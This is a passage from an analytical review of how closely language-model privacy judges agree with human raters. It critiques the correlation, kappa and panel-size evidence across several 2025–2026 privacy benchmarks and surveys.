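Zhu and colleagues also don't explain how they got from a rubric for rating entities to a scorer that rates whole texts. The method they chose can change which of two texts ranks as more private. Suppose one text contains only a name, rated 0.9, and another contains an age, a diagnosis and a region, rated 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The text with the name scores higher if each text gets the rating of its riskiest entity (0.9 against 0.6), but lower if the ratings are added up (0.9 against 1.1).

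### Does the check match the use?

Even if all the missing details were reassuring, the correlation would show only that the scorer puts whole texts in roughly the right order. TRIP-RAG instead uses the drop in a text's score when one entity is removed, and a scorer that orders texts well can still estimate these drops badly.

In this invented example, people and a model each rate three texts as written, with the name masked, and with the age masked.

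| Text | Rater | As written | Name masked | Age masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | Model | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 2 | People | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 3 | People | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Model | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

For the three texts as written, ρ is 1.00, and across all nine versions it is 0.95. But people think masking the name removes twice as much risk as masking the age, and the model's scores imply the opposite in every text. A system using this model would prioritize the wrong entity all three times. The correlation stays high because the texts differ from one another far more than the versions of a single text do. Zhu and colleagues describe no human ratings of masked texts, so their check doesn't test the quantity TRIP-RAG depends on.

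A constant offset in the scores cancels out in the subtraction, but compressing the scale can change which entities TRIP-RAG masks, even though it leaves ρ unchanged. Suppose masking a name lowers the privacy score by 0.40 and the deductions for relevance and meaning total 0.30, so the name's priority is 0.10. Masking an age lowers the score by 0.10 and the deductions total 0.05, so its priority is 0.05. With the ChatDoctor threshold of 0.0526, TRIP-RAG masks the name and keeps the age. If the scorer halves every privacy score, the name's priority falls to −0.10 and the age's to 0.00, so TRIP-RAG masks neither. Lowering the threshold wouldn't restore the original choice, because the age now ranks above the name.

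Meisenbacher and colleagues found that people mostly chose 1 or 2 on their five-point scale, while models tended to choose 3 or 4. Because model scores can differ in level from human scores, a threshold needs its own check. Zhu and colleagues did one when they set their thresholds. They had a large language model read a small number of samples and list the entities that had to be removed, then looked at the priorities of those entities. Two more researchers reviewed the lists and found that the model had included every entity they would have masked, along with some they considered unnecessary.

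This evidence reflects the actual use more closely than ρ does, and masking too much is safer for privacy than masking too little. But Zhu and colleagues report no counts. The result means little without the number of extra entities, because a model that listed every entity in every text would also include all of the researchers' choices.

*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for leaks between cooperating AI agents, has a better-documented threshold. A privacy specialist labelled 200 segments of agent activity, and the researchers used these labels to set their judge's cutoff at 0.72. An expert later reviewed 100 detected leaks and confirmed 94% of them (95% confidence interval 87.4% to 97.8%). This second review shows that the system's detections are usually correct, but not how many leaks it missed, because the expert saw only the detected ones.

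The best evidence for TRIP-RAG comes from a simulated attack that tries to extract private entities through the system's answers. The leak rate fell from 0.23 to 0.17 on ChatDoctor and from 0.63 to 0.33 on EnronQA, so the system as a whole offers some protection, regardless of its scorer's ρ. It is unclear how much the scorer contributes, because Zhu and colleagues tested TRIP-RAG without its relevance and meaning scores but never without its privacy score. A simple test would be to compare TRIP-RAG with a version that masks the same number of entities at random.

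### Which kind of privacy does the rubric measure?

Under the rubric, a diagnosis belongs at Level 1, alongside California and below a person's age. Common symptoms and drug names belong at Level 0. This order is reasonable for ranking identifiability, since thousands of people share a diagnosis, but it would be strange for ranking sensitivity, because most people would rather reveal their age than their medical history.

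In one of the paper's examples, a 32-year-old man asks a doctor whether certain medicines might help him and his wife conceive. TRIP-RAG hides his age and gender but keeps the names of the medicines and the words "3 months back I have married but still no hope for baby". This makes him harder to trace but leaves the most intimate part of his message visible.

The rubric's focus follows from the part of the GDPR that the annotators studied. Article 4 defines personal data by whether it relates to an identifiable person. Article 9 gives extra protection to special categories such as health and political beliefs. Grötzner and Tippe, in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (2026), use both articles in a tool that rewrites prompts before they reach an outside company's model. They label the two kinds of information separately. They too let a medical condition remain in a prompt if nobody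 can link it to a person.

Hiding identities while keeping medical content is a sensible goal for a medical knowledge base. But the 0.91 is at most evidence that a model can learn how two researchers rate identifiability, not that it can judge how private a text is.

### Why yes-or-no labels need different measures

Many privacy benchmarks ask a model the simpler question of whether a response discloses a particular private fact. The case for rank correlation is much weaker for these yes-or-no labels, because they have no unevenly spaced levels, and a judge that answers yes too often is making mistakes rather than using a different scale.

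With two labels, ρ and Cohen's kappa depend on the same four counts: leaks caught, leaks missed, false alarms, and harmless responses passed. Kappa is the more natural choice because it measures whether the labels match and researchers can compare it with the kappa between two people. Neither measure shows whether a judge's errors are missed leaks or false alarms.

Suppose 50 of 100 responses contain a leak. One judge misses ten leaks and raises no false alarms, while a second catches every leak but raises ten false alarms. Both have 90% agreement, a kappa of 0.80 and a ρ of 0.82. Yet a benchmark would report a leak rate of 40% with the first judge and 60% with the second.

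Several recent papers contain checks of this kind. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant in a workplace group chat reveals its user's private information. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that write messages using company files. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) trains models to give an intern less detail than an executive. *PersistBench* (2026) is about assistants that bring up remembered facts where they don't belong, and *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) is about facts that readers can still work out after a tool has removed the identifying words.

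| Check | Human raters | Items | Agreement with people | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 trained researchers | Not reported | ρ 0.91 on both datasets | Not reported |
| Grötzner and Tippe | 1 expert, with another reviewing disagreements | 127 prompts | α 0.50 to 1.00, depending on the category | 47 conflicting labels, mostly about overlapping categories |
| Ruzzetti and colleagues | Apparently 1 | 103 responses | κ 0.87 to 0.92 | Direction not reported |
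| Fu and colleagues | 3 employees | About 360 judgments | 88% match with the majority | 38 leaks missed, 5 false alarms |
| Srivastav and colleagues | 3 blinded experts | 30 responses | 97% match with the majority | 1 error, direction not reported |
| *PersistBench* | 1 | 52 responses | κ 0.57 | 3 leaks missed, 8 false alarms |
| *BodhiPromptShield* | 1 author, with two readers checking | 102 items | κ 0.09 | 9 facts missed, 33 false alarms |

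The number of judgments for Fu and colleagues and the error counts for *PersistBench* and *BodhiPromptShield* were calculated from the percentages in those papers. The *PersistBench* row treats a score of 3 or more as a leak. On the full 1-to-5 scale, that judge's exact agreement was 54% and its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.63.

### What the direction of the errors changes

Fu and colleagues concluded that their leak rates are a lower bound because the judge's errors were mostly missed leaks. The shortfall may be larger than the modest one they describe. In about 360 judgments, the judge missed 38 leaks and raised 5 false alarms, which makes the measured leak rate about nine percentage points too low. The nine models in their benchmark had average leak rates of 6% to 27%, so if the checked sample was typical, some of the true rates could be double the reported ones.

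The *PersistBench* judge errs in the other direction. It flagged 25 of the 52 responses, compared with the annotator's 20, so it would report a leak rate of 48% instead of 38%. The researchers prefer this bias because it makes missed leaks less likely. That makes sense for a safety filter, but a benchmark's leak rate is wrong whether its judge flags too many responses or too few. A comparison of leak rates from these two benchmarks would partly reflect their judges' opposite biases.

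Ruzzetti and colleagues report high agreement but don't separate missed leaks from false alarms. They instruct the judge to answer no if finding the leak takes subtle interpretation, so missed leaks are probably the more common error. The checked responses came from three small models, Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen3, but the same judge also scored GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment with group chats, those two leaked information in about a quarter of cases, compared with 59% to 70% for the three small models. If the stronger models' leaks are also harder to spot, the judge may miss more of them than the check suggests.

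Other figures are based on few items. Srivastav and colleagues spread 30 responses over two datasets and five methods, about three for each pairing of dataset and method. The judge matched the experts' majority on 29 of the 30. *AgentCIScope* (2026), another benchmark for leaks by AI agents, reports 92.0% agreement on 50 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.2% to 96.8%. The same formula gives an interval from 83% to 99% for 29 out of 30. Srivastav and colleagues fairly describe their audit as a sanity check.

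They also repeated the evaluation with a judge from another company. The measured leak rate of an untrained model rose from 46.5% to 51.2%, while that of their trained model fell from 6.3% to 4.5%. The trained model leaked far less with both judges, so the ranking of the methods is well supported. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the untrained model leaked about seven times as often as the trained one with the original judge and more than eleven times as often with the other.

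### How well do the people agree?

A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often the people agree with one another. In the check by Fu and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed on 84% to 86% of the items, and the judge agreed with individual annotators on 83% to 91%, about as often as they agreed with one another. In *MedPriv-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical question answering, the automatic leak detector matched human labels on 74.7% of 350 responses, while the human raters matched each other on 85.4%. The detector therefore agreed with people considerably less often than they agreed with each other, though the researchers call its agreement strong alignment.

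Sometimes the human labels are weak. For *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can detect combinations of revealing details, pairs of reviewers decided whether documents were good enough to include. They agreed on 70% of documents, with a kappa of 0.198. Three quarters of their reviews were passes, and two people passing documents at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. The researchers attribute the low kappa to this imbalance, but the reviewers still agreed only slightly more often than chance, so a model's agreement with either of them would be little evidence that it is a good judge.

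Grötzner and Tippe had a second expert examine every label on which the model and the first expert disagreed. The second expert attributed 41 of the 47 disagreements to overlapping categories and one to a mistake by the first expert. Of the remaining five, the second expert agreed with the model on three. In one of those three, the first expert had overlooked that an unpublished thesis topic could be confidential. This kind of review is useful, but it can't find errors that the model and the first expert share, because nobody rechecks the labels on which they agree.

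### Results that one overall figure would conceal

Grötzner and Tippe also report agreement separately for each kind of information. On the original prompts, Krippendorff's α was 1.00 for whether a prompt contained personal data at all. It was 0.66 for personal data that emerges only from a combination of details, and 0.50 for business secrets and other confidential information revealed in the same indirect way. The model is therefore least reliable on indirect disclosures, which pattern-matching software misses and which the tool is mainly meant to catch.

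After the tool had rewritten the prompts, α for health data and other special categories was 0.00, although the model and the expert disagreed on only one of the 127 prompts. Almost no sensitive data was left, so a single disagreement was enough to reduce α to zero. Grötzner and Tippe therefore report the number of disagreements next to the coefficients. The counts rule out widespread disagreement, but they can't show that the model would notice health data that the tool had failed to remove, because the sample contained almost none.

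Grötzner and Tippe also checked a different model from the one people would use. The tool is meant to run on a user's own equipment so that private prompts never leave it, but they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs on Google's servers, as a stand-in for a future local model. They had also tried three local models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and α for indirectly revealed special-category data was about 0.00. Their main results therefore show what the method can do with a strong model, but give little evidence about a version that someone could run on a home computer in 2025.

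They had also hoped to use Gemini to judge whether rewriting a prompt made the answer less useful. But in a check on one set of answers, α for serious loss of information rose from 0.66 to 0.78 when they reversed the order in which the model saw the two answers, so they gave the task to human coders instead.

### A check that reversed the result

*BodhiPromptShield* tests whether its tool hides facts, not just the words that express them. A judge model with 27 billion parameters made 3,564 decisions about whether a reader could still learn a given fact from the cleaned texts. It answered yes about equally often for every cleaning method, which suggested that none of them hid much. A simple measure of word overlap suggested the same.

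One of the researchers then answered the same question for 102 items, without seeing the judge's answers or knowing which method had produced each text. Agreement between the judge and this researcher was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.087). According to the human labels, readers could learn the fact from all of the unprotected texts, but from only 24% to 53% of the cleaned ones, depending on the method.

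Ratings from a single annotator who is also an author are weak evidence, so a reader from outside the team rated all 102 items from scratch. The two people agreed with a kappa of 0.739, while the judge's kappa with the outside reader was only 0.120. The researchers also tried three other judges, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.491, still well below the agreement between the two people. With only 17 items per method, the exact rates are uncertain, but they were clearly lower for every method than for the unprotected texts.

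## How closely do model ratings match those of larger groups of people?

Comparing a model with one to three annotators can't show whether it shares the views of people in general or only of those few. Two studies with larger panels seem to reach conflicting conclusions. Meisenbacher and colleagues, who had 677 people rate texts, conclude that language models can accurately represent a general human view of privacy. Wu and colleagues, who had 94 people rate an AI assistant's responses, conclude that models estimate users' views poorly. The panels did different tasks, though, and a model can match either a panel's average rating or the ratings of its individual members.

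### 677 people and a five-point scale

Meisenbacher and colleagues asked people and models to rate 250 texts on the same scale:

| Rating | Label | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | No private or sensitive information, and no direct or indirect identifiers |
| 2 | Mostly not private | Perhaps some indirect identifiers, but little sensitive information |
| 3 | Somewhat private | Some direct or indirect identifiers, and somewhat personal |
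| 4 | Very private | Several direct or indirect identifiers, and clearly personal |
| 5 | Extremely private | Highly sensitive information, such as direct identifiers, that clearly should not be public |

They took 25 texts from each of ten public datasets, which range from tweets and restaurant reviews to medical questions and anonymous confessions. For seven of the datasets, they trained a small model to guess who wrote each text (or, for one set of reviews, the writer's gender). They sorted the texts by the model's confidence in its guesses and picked 25 spread evenly along the list. This ensures a mix of texts whose writers are easy and hard to identify, but not necessarily a mix of mild and sensitive topics. For the other three datasets, they chose texts at random.

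The participants came from 45 countries, mostly in Europe and Africa. Each rated 20 texts, two from every dataset, so each text received about 55 ratings. Some items were attention checks telling participants to select 3, and the researchers excluded the eight people who failed at least one. A mean of 55 ratings would hardly change if a few participants were replaced, so it is a far steadier reference than two or three annotators can provide. Such panels are rare partly because collecting so many ratings is expensive.

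### How much people agreed, and how much models did

Meisenbacher and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. They don't report Spearman's ρ, so readers can't compare their results directly with the ρ of 0.91 that Zhu and colleagues found for their scorer.

Across all participants, α was 0.39, which is low agreement under a convention that Wu and colleagues cite (anything below 0.67). Everyone had the same written scale, so the disagreement probably comes mostly from different ideas of what is private and partly from carelessness.

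People's backgrounds explain little of their disagreement about privacy risk. The average rating was 2.4 among North Americans, Europeans and Africans, and between 2.3 and 2.4 in every age group. Agreement within groups did vary, from 0.49 among North Americans and 0.45 among Europeans to 0.31 among Africans and 0.22 among people with doctorates. Because people disagreed mainly with others in their own group, a researcher could not capture these differences by collecting one average per country or age group.

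Meisenbacher and colleagues also averaged α across pairs of participants, which gave 0.54. This figure is less reliable than the 0.39, because two people who each rate 20 of 250 texts share only 1.6 texts on average, and an α based on one or two texts is almost meaningless. The paper gives no minimum overlap for including a pair.

The 13 models rated all 250 texts. Their agreement with one another varied greatly by kind of model. Here, "closed" models are those a company offers only as a service, and "open" models are those anyone can download.

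| Models compared | α |
|---|---|
| All 13, with the short prompt | 0.54 |
| All 13, with the full scale in the prompt | 0.58 |
| Seven closed models | 0.84 |
| Six open models | 0.37 |
| Three OpenAI models | 0.98 |
| Two largest open models | 0.83 |
| Two smallest open models | 0.13 |

Model size seems to explain the gap between closed and open models. The two largest open models, with 70 billion and 12 billion parameters, agreed with people about as well as the closed models, while the two smallest, with 1 billion each, barely agreed at all. Someone who needs to keep private texts on their own machine could therefore use an open model, but in mid-2025 a very small one would not have been good enough.

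Many pairs of models agreed better than the average pair of people, which Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest may mean that models are more objective than people. Agreement among models is evidence of reliability but only weak evidence of validity. The three OpenAI models agree so closely (α = 0.98) that they are almost a single rater, and any bias in one is likely to be in all three.

### Matching the average person or matching individuals

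A model can agree closely with the panel's mean rating but much less closely with individual members. When Loiseau and colleagues later tested other models on the same texts and human ratings, Mistral Large 3 had an α of 0.716 with the panel mean but an average of 0.502 with individual participants. Meisenbacher and colleagues found the same pattern in their 13 models.

Much of this gap comes from averaging, which cancels out individual habits and opinions and so makes the mean easier to predict than any one person's rating. In this invented example, Ann looks for identifying details, Ben looks at the topic, and a model gives every text exactly the average of their two ratings.

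| Text | Ann | Ben | Mean | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parcel complaint signed with name and address | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anonymous post about depression | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Medical letter naming the patient | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The model's ratings match the mean on all four texts, but they match Ann's and Ben's only on the two texts where Ann and Ben agree. On the other two, the model's ratings fall between theirs. Its ρ is 1.00 with the mean and 0.95 with each person, while Ann and Ben have a ρ of only 0.80 with each other. The model can agree with both people better than they agree with each other without any special insight into privacy, because a rating between two opinions is closer to each than they are to one another.

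For the same reason, Mistral's 0.716 and the 0.39 among people don't show that the model is a better judge than a person. An ordinary participant would also agree more closely with the mean than with another participant. A fair test would measure how closely the model and a single person each agree with the mean of everyone else. Neither paper reports this, but anyone could calculate it from the ratings that Meisenbacher and colleagues have published.

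The comparison with individuals has a similar problem. Loiseau and colleagues infer that their best model disagrees with people about as much as people disagree with one another, because its average α with individual participants, 0.514, is close to the 0.54 between pairs of people. That may be true, but the model rated the same 20 texts as each participant, while any two participants had only one or two texts in common. Using pairs of people who had rated the same 20 texts would make the comparison more reliable, but the survey wasn't designed to produce such pairs.

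### Do models rate texts as more private than people do?

The 13 models together chose ratings of 3 and 4 more often than people did, so Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models may tend to overestimate privacy sensitivity. The averages for each model support a narrower conclusion.

| Rater | Average rating |
|---|---|
| All participants | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 | 2.2 each |
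| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3.6 |

Five of the seven closed models rated the texts as slightly less private than people did. Of the models tested, mainly the small ones overestimated how private the texts were. The four highest average ratings all came from open models with at most 4 billion parameters. The smallest Llama model gave even tweets an average of 3.2, so a tool that used it to warn people about texts rated 3 or above would warn them constantly.

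Averaging explains some of the remaining difference. The mean rating from 55 people is 1 only if all of them choose 1. GPT-4o gave nearly all 25 tweets a 1, while people's ratings of the same tweets averaged 1.6. Most participants may well have agreed with GPT-4o, but others saw something private in at least some of them, and a single model score can't show that disagreement.

Meisenbacher and colleagues also point out that in every dataset, at least one model's average rating came within 0.1 of the human average. This is weak evidence of a match, because at least one of 13 models is likely to come close, and it is not the same model each time. Averages over 25 texts can also agree when the ratings of the individual texts do not.

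People and models gave different reasons for their ratings. Of the 479 participants who answered a question about how they had decided, some considered not only identifying details and topics but also whether the text seemed meant for the public, or how embarrassed the writer would be if it had their name on it. The models rarely gave reasons beyond sensitivity and identifiability, and they often listed the identifying details one by one.

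The models followed the instructions closely, since every level of the scale mentions identifiers and none mentions embarrassment. This makes their ratings more consistent but ties the result to one wording of the scale. A scale based on embarrassment or harm might have changed the models' ratings more than people's, because many participants were already applying their own standards. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore warn against extending their results to other definitions of privacy.

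### Can a much smaller model do as well?

Loiseau and colleagues show that small models, which did poorly in the survey, can do much better when trained for this one task. This matters for anyone who can't send private texts to an outside company. The researchers had Mistral Large 3 rate 200,000 texts from the same ten datasets, excluding the 250 that people had rated, and trained small models on its ratings. The best of these models, Ettin-150M, has less than a thousandth as many parameters as Mistral Large 3.

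Ettin-150M gave the same rating as Mistral Large 3 on 74.9% of texts it hadn't seen in training. A model that always answered 1 would have matched on 45.9%. Most of Ettin-150M's errors were only one point, usually in the middle of the scale.

| Model | α with the panel mean | Average α with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Ettin-150M (trained on Mistral's ratings) | 0.737 | 0.514 |
| Mistral Large 3 (the teacher) | 0.716 | 0.502 |
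| Ettin-17M (trained on Mistral's ratings) | 0.708 | 0.498 |
| Mistral 7B (prompted, no special training) | 0.563 | 0.409 |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between a model and the annotators whose ratings it was trained on. The Ettin models were trained only on Mistral's ratings, so they can't have memorised the panel's rating habits. However, the 250 test texts come from the same ten sources as the training texts, so the result might not carry over to other kinds of writing.

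The student model scores 0.021 higher than its teacher in the table, but a difference that small on 250 texts could easily be chance, and Loiseau and colleagues give no confidence interval. They caution against concluding that the student has surpassed its teacher. They suggest that training on many examples may have smoothed out random variation in the teacher's ratings, but they haven't tested this explanation.

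Ettin-17M has only 17 million parameters, yet it agrees with the panel mean almost as closely as Mistral Large 3 does. A model that small probably can't reason deeply about what a disclosure would mean for its author, so much of what people agree on must be predictable from simple features, such as whether a text is about mental illness or a restaurant meal. An α above 0.7 on these texts therefore doesn't show that a rater can handle subtler cases.

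### The masked court judgments

Ettin-150M also scored judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The share it rated harmless rose from 25% to 84% after Loiseau and colleagues masked every identifying detail that experts had marked.

The results for partial masking are harder to interpret. Masking only direct identifiers, about three per judgment, lowered the score by 0.34. Masking only indirect ones, such as age, nationality and profession, lowered it by 0.23, although there were about 35 per judgment. Masking both lowered it by 1.86, more than three times the sum of the separate effects. Loiseau and colleagues suggest that each kind of identifier increases the privacy risk of the other, since a name shows whom the sensitive details are about.

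The wording of the scale may explain the same result more simply. Under the definition the model learned, a text earns a 1 (harmless) only if it has neither direct nor indirect identifiers. Removing one kind leaves the other, so the text still can't earn a 1. If this explanation is right, the jump comes from the rule for assigning a 1 and is weak evidence of how much risk each step removes.

The score rose after 30% of the words were blacked out at random. According to Loiseau and colleagues, random masking disrupts the text while leaving identifying content in place. That could explain why the score didn't fall, but not why it rose. Masks alone don't always raise scores, as the fully masked judgments show, but random masking removes far more words and leaves a much more broken text. A comparison with text whose words were randomly deleted, without black marks, would help separate the effect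 of the marks from that of the missing words.

No people rated the masked judgments, so the α of 0.737 doesn't cover this use. Loiseau and colleagues warn that the score reflects perceived sensitivity and should not be used to measure the risk that an attacker could re-identify someone. A court or company deciding whether to publish masked documents would usually need to know that risk.

### Rating a response in its context

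Wu and colleagues gave people a harder task, rating GPT-5's responses to 90 scenarios from the PrivacyLens benchmark. In each scenario, an assistant has to complete a job, such as answering an email, using notes or messages that contain private information. GPT-5 wrote one response per scenario, with instructions to protect privacy. The 94 participants, all in the United States, each saw five scenarios with their responses, and at least five people rated each response.

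Three questions were about helpfulness: whether the response completed the task, how helpful it was, and whether the participant would use it. Four were about privacy: how sensitive the information was, how likely the participant would be to share it with a language model, whether the response respected privacy norms, and whether it respected the participant's own preferences. Five models then answered the same questions five times each, with a prompt to imagine being the user in the scenario.

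People agreed with one another about as little as in the larger survey, with an α of 0.36. Each model's ratings varied little across its five runs, with an α ranging from 0.88 for Mistral to 0.98 for Qwen-3. The α across all 25 runs of the five models was 0.78.

The models also used a much narrower range of answers. When rating whether a response respected privacy norms, participants chose opposite ends of the scale in 30% of the scenarios. GPT-5's runs did so in 1%, and the other models' runs never did. When rating helpfulness, all participants agreed in only 6% of the scenarios, while Qwen-3's five runs agreed in 99%. Running a model repeatedly therefore can't replace a panel, because it shows how much the model's output varies by chance, which has little to do with how much people's opinions vary.

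Wu and colleagues then compared the models' average ratings with the participants' averages, using Spearman's ρ:

| Questions | GPT-5 | Qwen-3 | Gemma-3 | Llama-3.3 | Mistral | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Helpfulness | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The reported range for these results, 0.24 to 0.68, leaves out Mistral's 0.07 on privacy, which is not significantly different from zero. Pooling the models gave a ρ of 0.59 on privacy, lower than GPT-5's alone. The results for helpfulness may be weaker partly because participants said more than 90% of the time that the response completed the task, which left few differences for a model to detect.

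The models' explanations included some plain errors. In one scenario, all five participants flagged credit card details as sensitive, while Mistral's explanation stated that there was no explicitly sensitive information such as financial data. Mistral was the smallest of the five models, so this error is weak evidence about stronger ones. In a more worrying scenario, the assistant had to answer Emily's request for job-hunting tips, but its response described someone else's upcoming interview. Four of the five participants noticed that the response didn't answer her, but all five models, including GPT-5, rated it helpful in all 25 runs.

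### What the privacy correlations combine

GPT-5's ρ of 0.68 seems to combine all four privacy questions, which makes it hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues report that Llama-3.3's ρ of 0.27 is significant at p < 0.001. With 90 scenarios and one question, a ρ of that size would give a p-value of about 0.01. They must therefore have used more than 90 pairs of averages, presumably one for each combination of scenario and question.

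Pooling questions in this way can produce a high correlation for a model that can't rank the responses within each question. Suppose people give three responses average ratings of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 on the first question and 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 on the second. A model gives them 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0 on the first and 4.4, 4.2 and 4.0 on the second. Its order is backwards on both questions, so ρ is −1.00 for each. But across all six averages, ρ is 0.54, because the model, like people, gives higher ratings on the second question.

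This concern applies to Qwen-3, which answered "agree" for every scenario when asked whether the response respected personal preferences. It therefore couldn't rank the scenarios on that question, yet its ρ for the privacy questions was 0.62. Pooling could also lower a correlation if a model ranked the scenarios well but its ratings for one question were too high or too low overall. Separate correlations for each question would settle this and would be easy to calculate from the data.

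### Why the two studies reached different results

| | Texts on their own | Responses in context |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | How private a text is | How sensitive a scenario is and how well a response handles it |
| Items | 250, from tweets to confessions | 90, all chosen to be privacy-sensitive |
| People | 677 in 45 countries | 94 in the United States |
| Ratings per item | About 55 | At least 5 |
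| Agreement among people | α 0.39 | α 0.36 |
| A strong model against the panel mean | Mistral Large 3, α 0.716 | GPT-5, ρ 0.68 on privacy |

Better models don't explain why the results were more favourable for texts rated on their own. In Loiseau and colleagues' tests, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model had an α of 0.563 with the panel mean, but its ρ on the privacy questions in context was just 0.07. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but that is unlikely to account for such a large drop. Llama 3.3 also did much worse in context. Meisenbacher and colleagues found it nearly as good as the closed models, but its ρ with Wu and colleagues' panel was 0.27.

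The switch from α to ρ doesn't explain the drop either. A constant offset between raters lowers α but doesn't affect ρ, so the switch should have raised the second study's figures, if it changed them at all.

The task is a more likely cause. A rater can judge isolated texts fairly well by recognising topics and identifiers. Someone judging a response also has to work out who will receive it, what they already know, and which details it needs to include. For example, a child's name may or may not be necessary in a message to a childcare support network. In one such scenario, three of five participants thought that including the name violated privacy norms.

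Two features of the study design also made high correlations harder to reach. Each response had about five ratings, so chance differences between participants had a large effect on the panel mean, and even a perfect model can't predict those differences. The items were more alike than those in the ten datasets, which include whole genres that nearly everyone considers harmless. In the study, every scenario was privacy-sensitive, the same careful model wrote every response, and participants judged that the responses respected privacy norms 78% of the time.

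Nobody has separated these causes by changing one at a time. Having 50 people rate the responses in context would show how much of the gap comes from noise in the panel mean. Until then, it is better to treat the ρ of 0.68 as a result for one small panel and one set of responses than as a limit on what models can do.

### Do newer models judge responses better?

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested models newer than GPT-5 on a similar task in *PrivacyAlign*. They collected labels from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of responses by AI agents, including whether each response leaked sensitive information. Pairs of annotators agreed on 78% of these labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56. The researchers then carefully labelled 60 of the responses themselves and judged both the models and the crowd against their own labels.

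| Rater | Kappa without human annotations | Kappa with annotations of the other response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Average of the four models | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Majority of the crowd annotators | 0.62 | |

On average, the models agreed less with the researchers' labels than the crowd's majority did. But GPT-5.5 did almost as well as the crowd without help, and 60 responses are too few to distinguish 0.59 from 0.62. Language models therefore shouldn't be treated as one kind of rater. The results also don't show that a more capable model is always a better judge, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the smaller Flash Lite.

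The right-hand column shows a practical way to improve a model rater. Each scenario had two responses, and the model was given annotators' comments on one before it rated the other. The comments showed which details people considered sensitive in that situation. In a separate test on new responses, such annotations also raised the average kappa between pairs of models from 0.47 to 0.71. The method still requires people to annotate every scenario, so it is most useful for benchmarks that researchers will reuse many times.

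One limitation is that the standard was the researchers' own judgement. A model could agree with them more closely than the crowd does because it has learned how privacy researchers think. That would be useful for applying a written policy consistently, but it wouldn't show that the model's ratings reflect what ordinary users want.

### The shared view and the range of views

Meisenbacher et al. and Wu et al. disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that people differ widely and that models don't reproduce those differences. They disagree about how closely models follow the panel mean. For texts on their own, the evidence that capable models follow it is fairly good, because it comes from hundreds of people and the result holds for a new teacher model and its student models. For responses in context, the best model of 2025 followed the mean only moderately, and the data are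 weaker.

Agreement with the mean may be enough for some uses. A team deciding which of 100,000 documents to check first needs a single ranking, and the average opinion is a reasonable basis for it. A rating that matches the average is less suitable for a writing assistant that warns an individual user. If half the panel rates a text 1 and the other half rates it 5, advice based on a score of 3 would be wrong for both halves.

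Researchers have tried to predict individual views by describing the person to the model. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) used 1,000 people's answers from five earlier surveys about sharing data with AI systems. It tested how well nine models predicted each person's answers, with and without information about that person. On the four- and five-point scales, only an exact match counted as correct.

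Without any personal information, the models averaged about 35%. Adding people's experience with AI and their stated attitudes to privacy raised the average to 38.6%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 40.4%. Demographic details alone helped least, which fits the finding that people of the same age or continent still disagree. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

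These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A prediction of 4 counts as wrong when the person chose 5, and people might not give exactly the same answers if asked again. The task also differs from rating a text, because the surveys asked mainly about people's own choices and preferences. Still, the small improvement suggests that a short profile contains little of what makes people's views of privacy differ.

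Simulating whole groups has also had mixed results. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated participants reproduce the results of 15 published studies. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models weren't reliably better. A score of 50 is less impressive than it sounds because, in the tests of behaviour, the scoring formula gives 50 points to a simulation in which the experiment has no effect.

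When the models in Flemings and Annavaram's study were given no information about a person, they tended to reason about what an average user would do. Their predictions were correct 39.9% of the time for people with moderate concern about privacy and moderate experience with AI, but 33.9% of the time for the most concerned people, who were often more restrictive than the models predicted. A privacy tool that relies on the average view is therefore likely to give these people too few warnings.

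## How much does a small panel distort the result?

A validation study samples both people and texts. If it has too few people, the correlation will be too low on average, because the panel mean still reflects its members' personal rating habits. Having too few texts makes the correlation imprecise, so repeating the study with new texts could give a much higher or lower figure. Adding texts doesn't correct for a small panel, so if two people rated 100,000 texts, the correlation would be precise but still too low.

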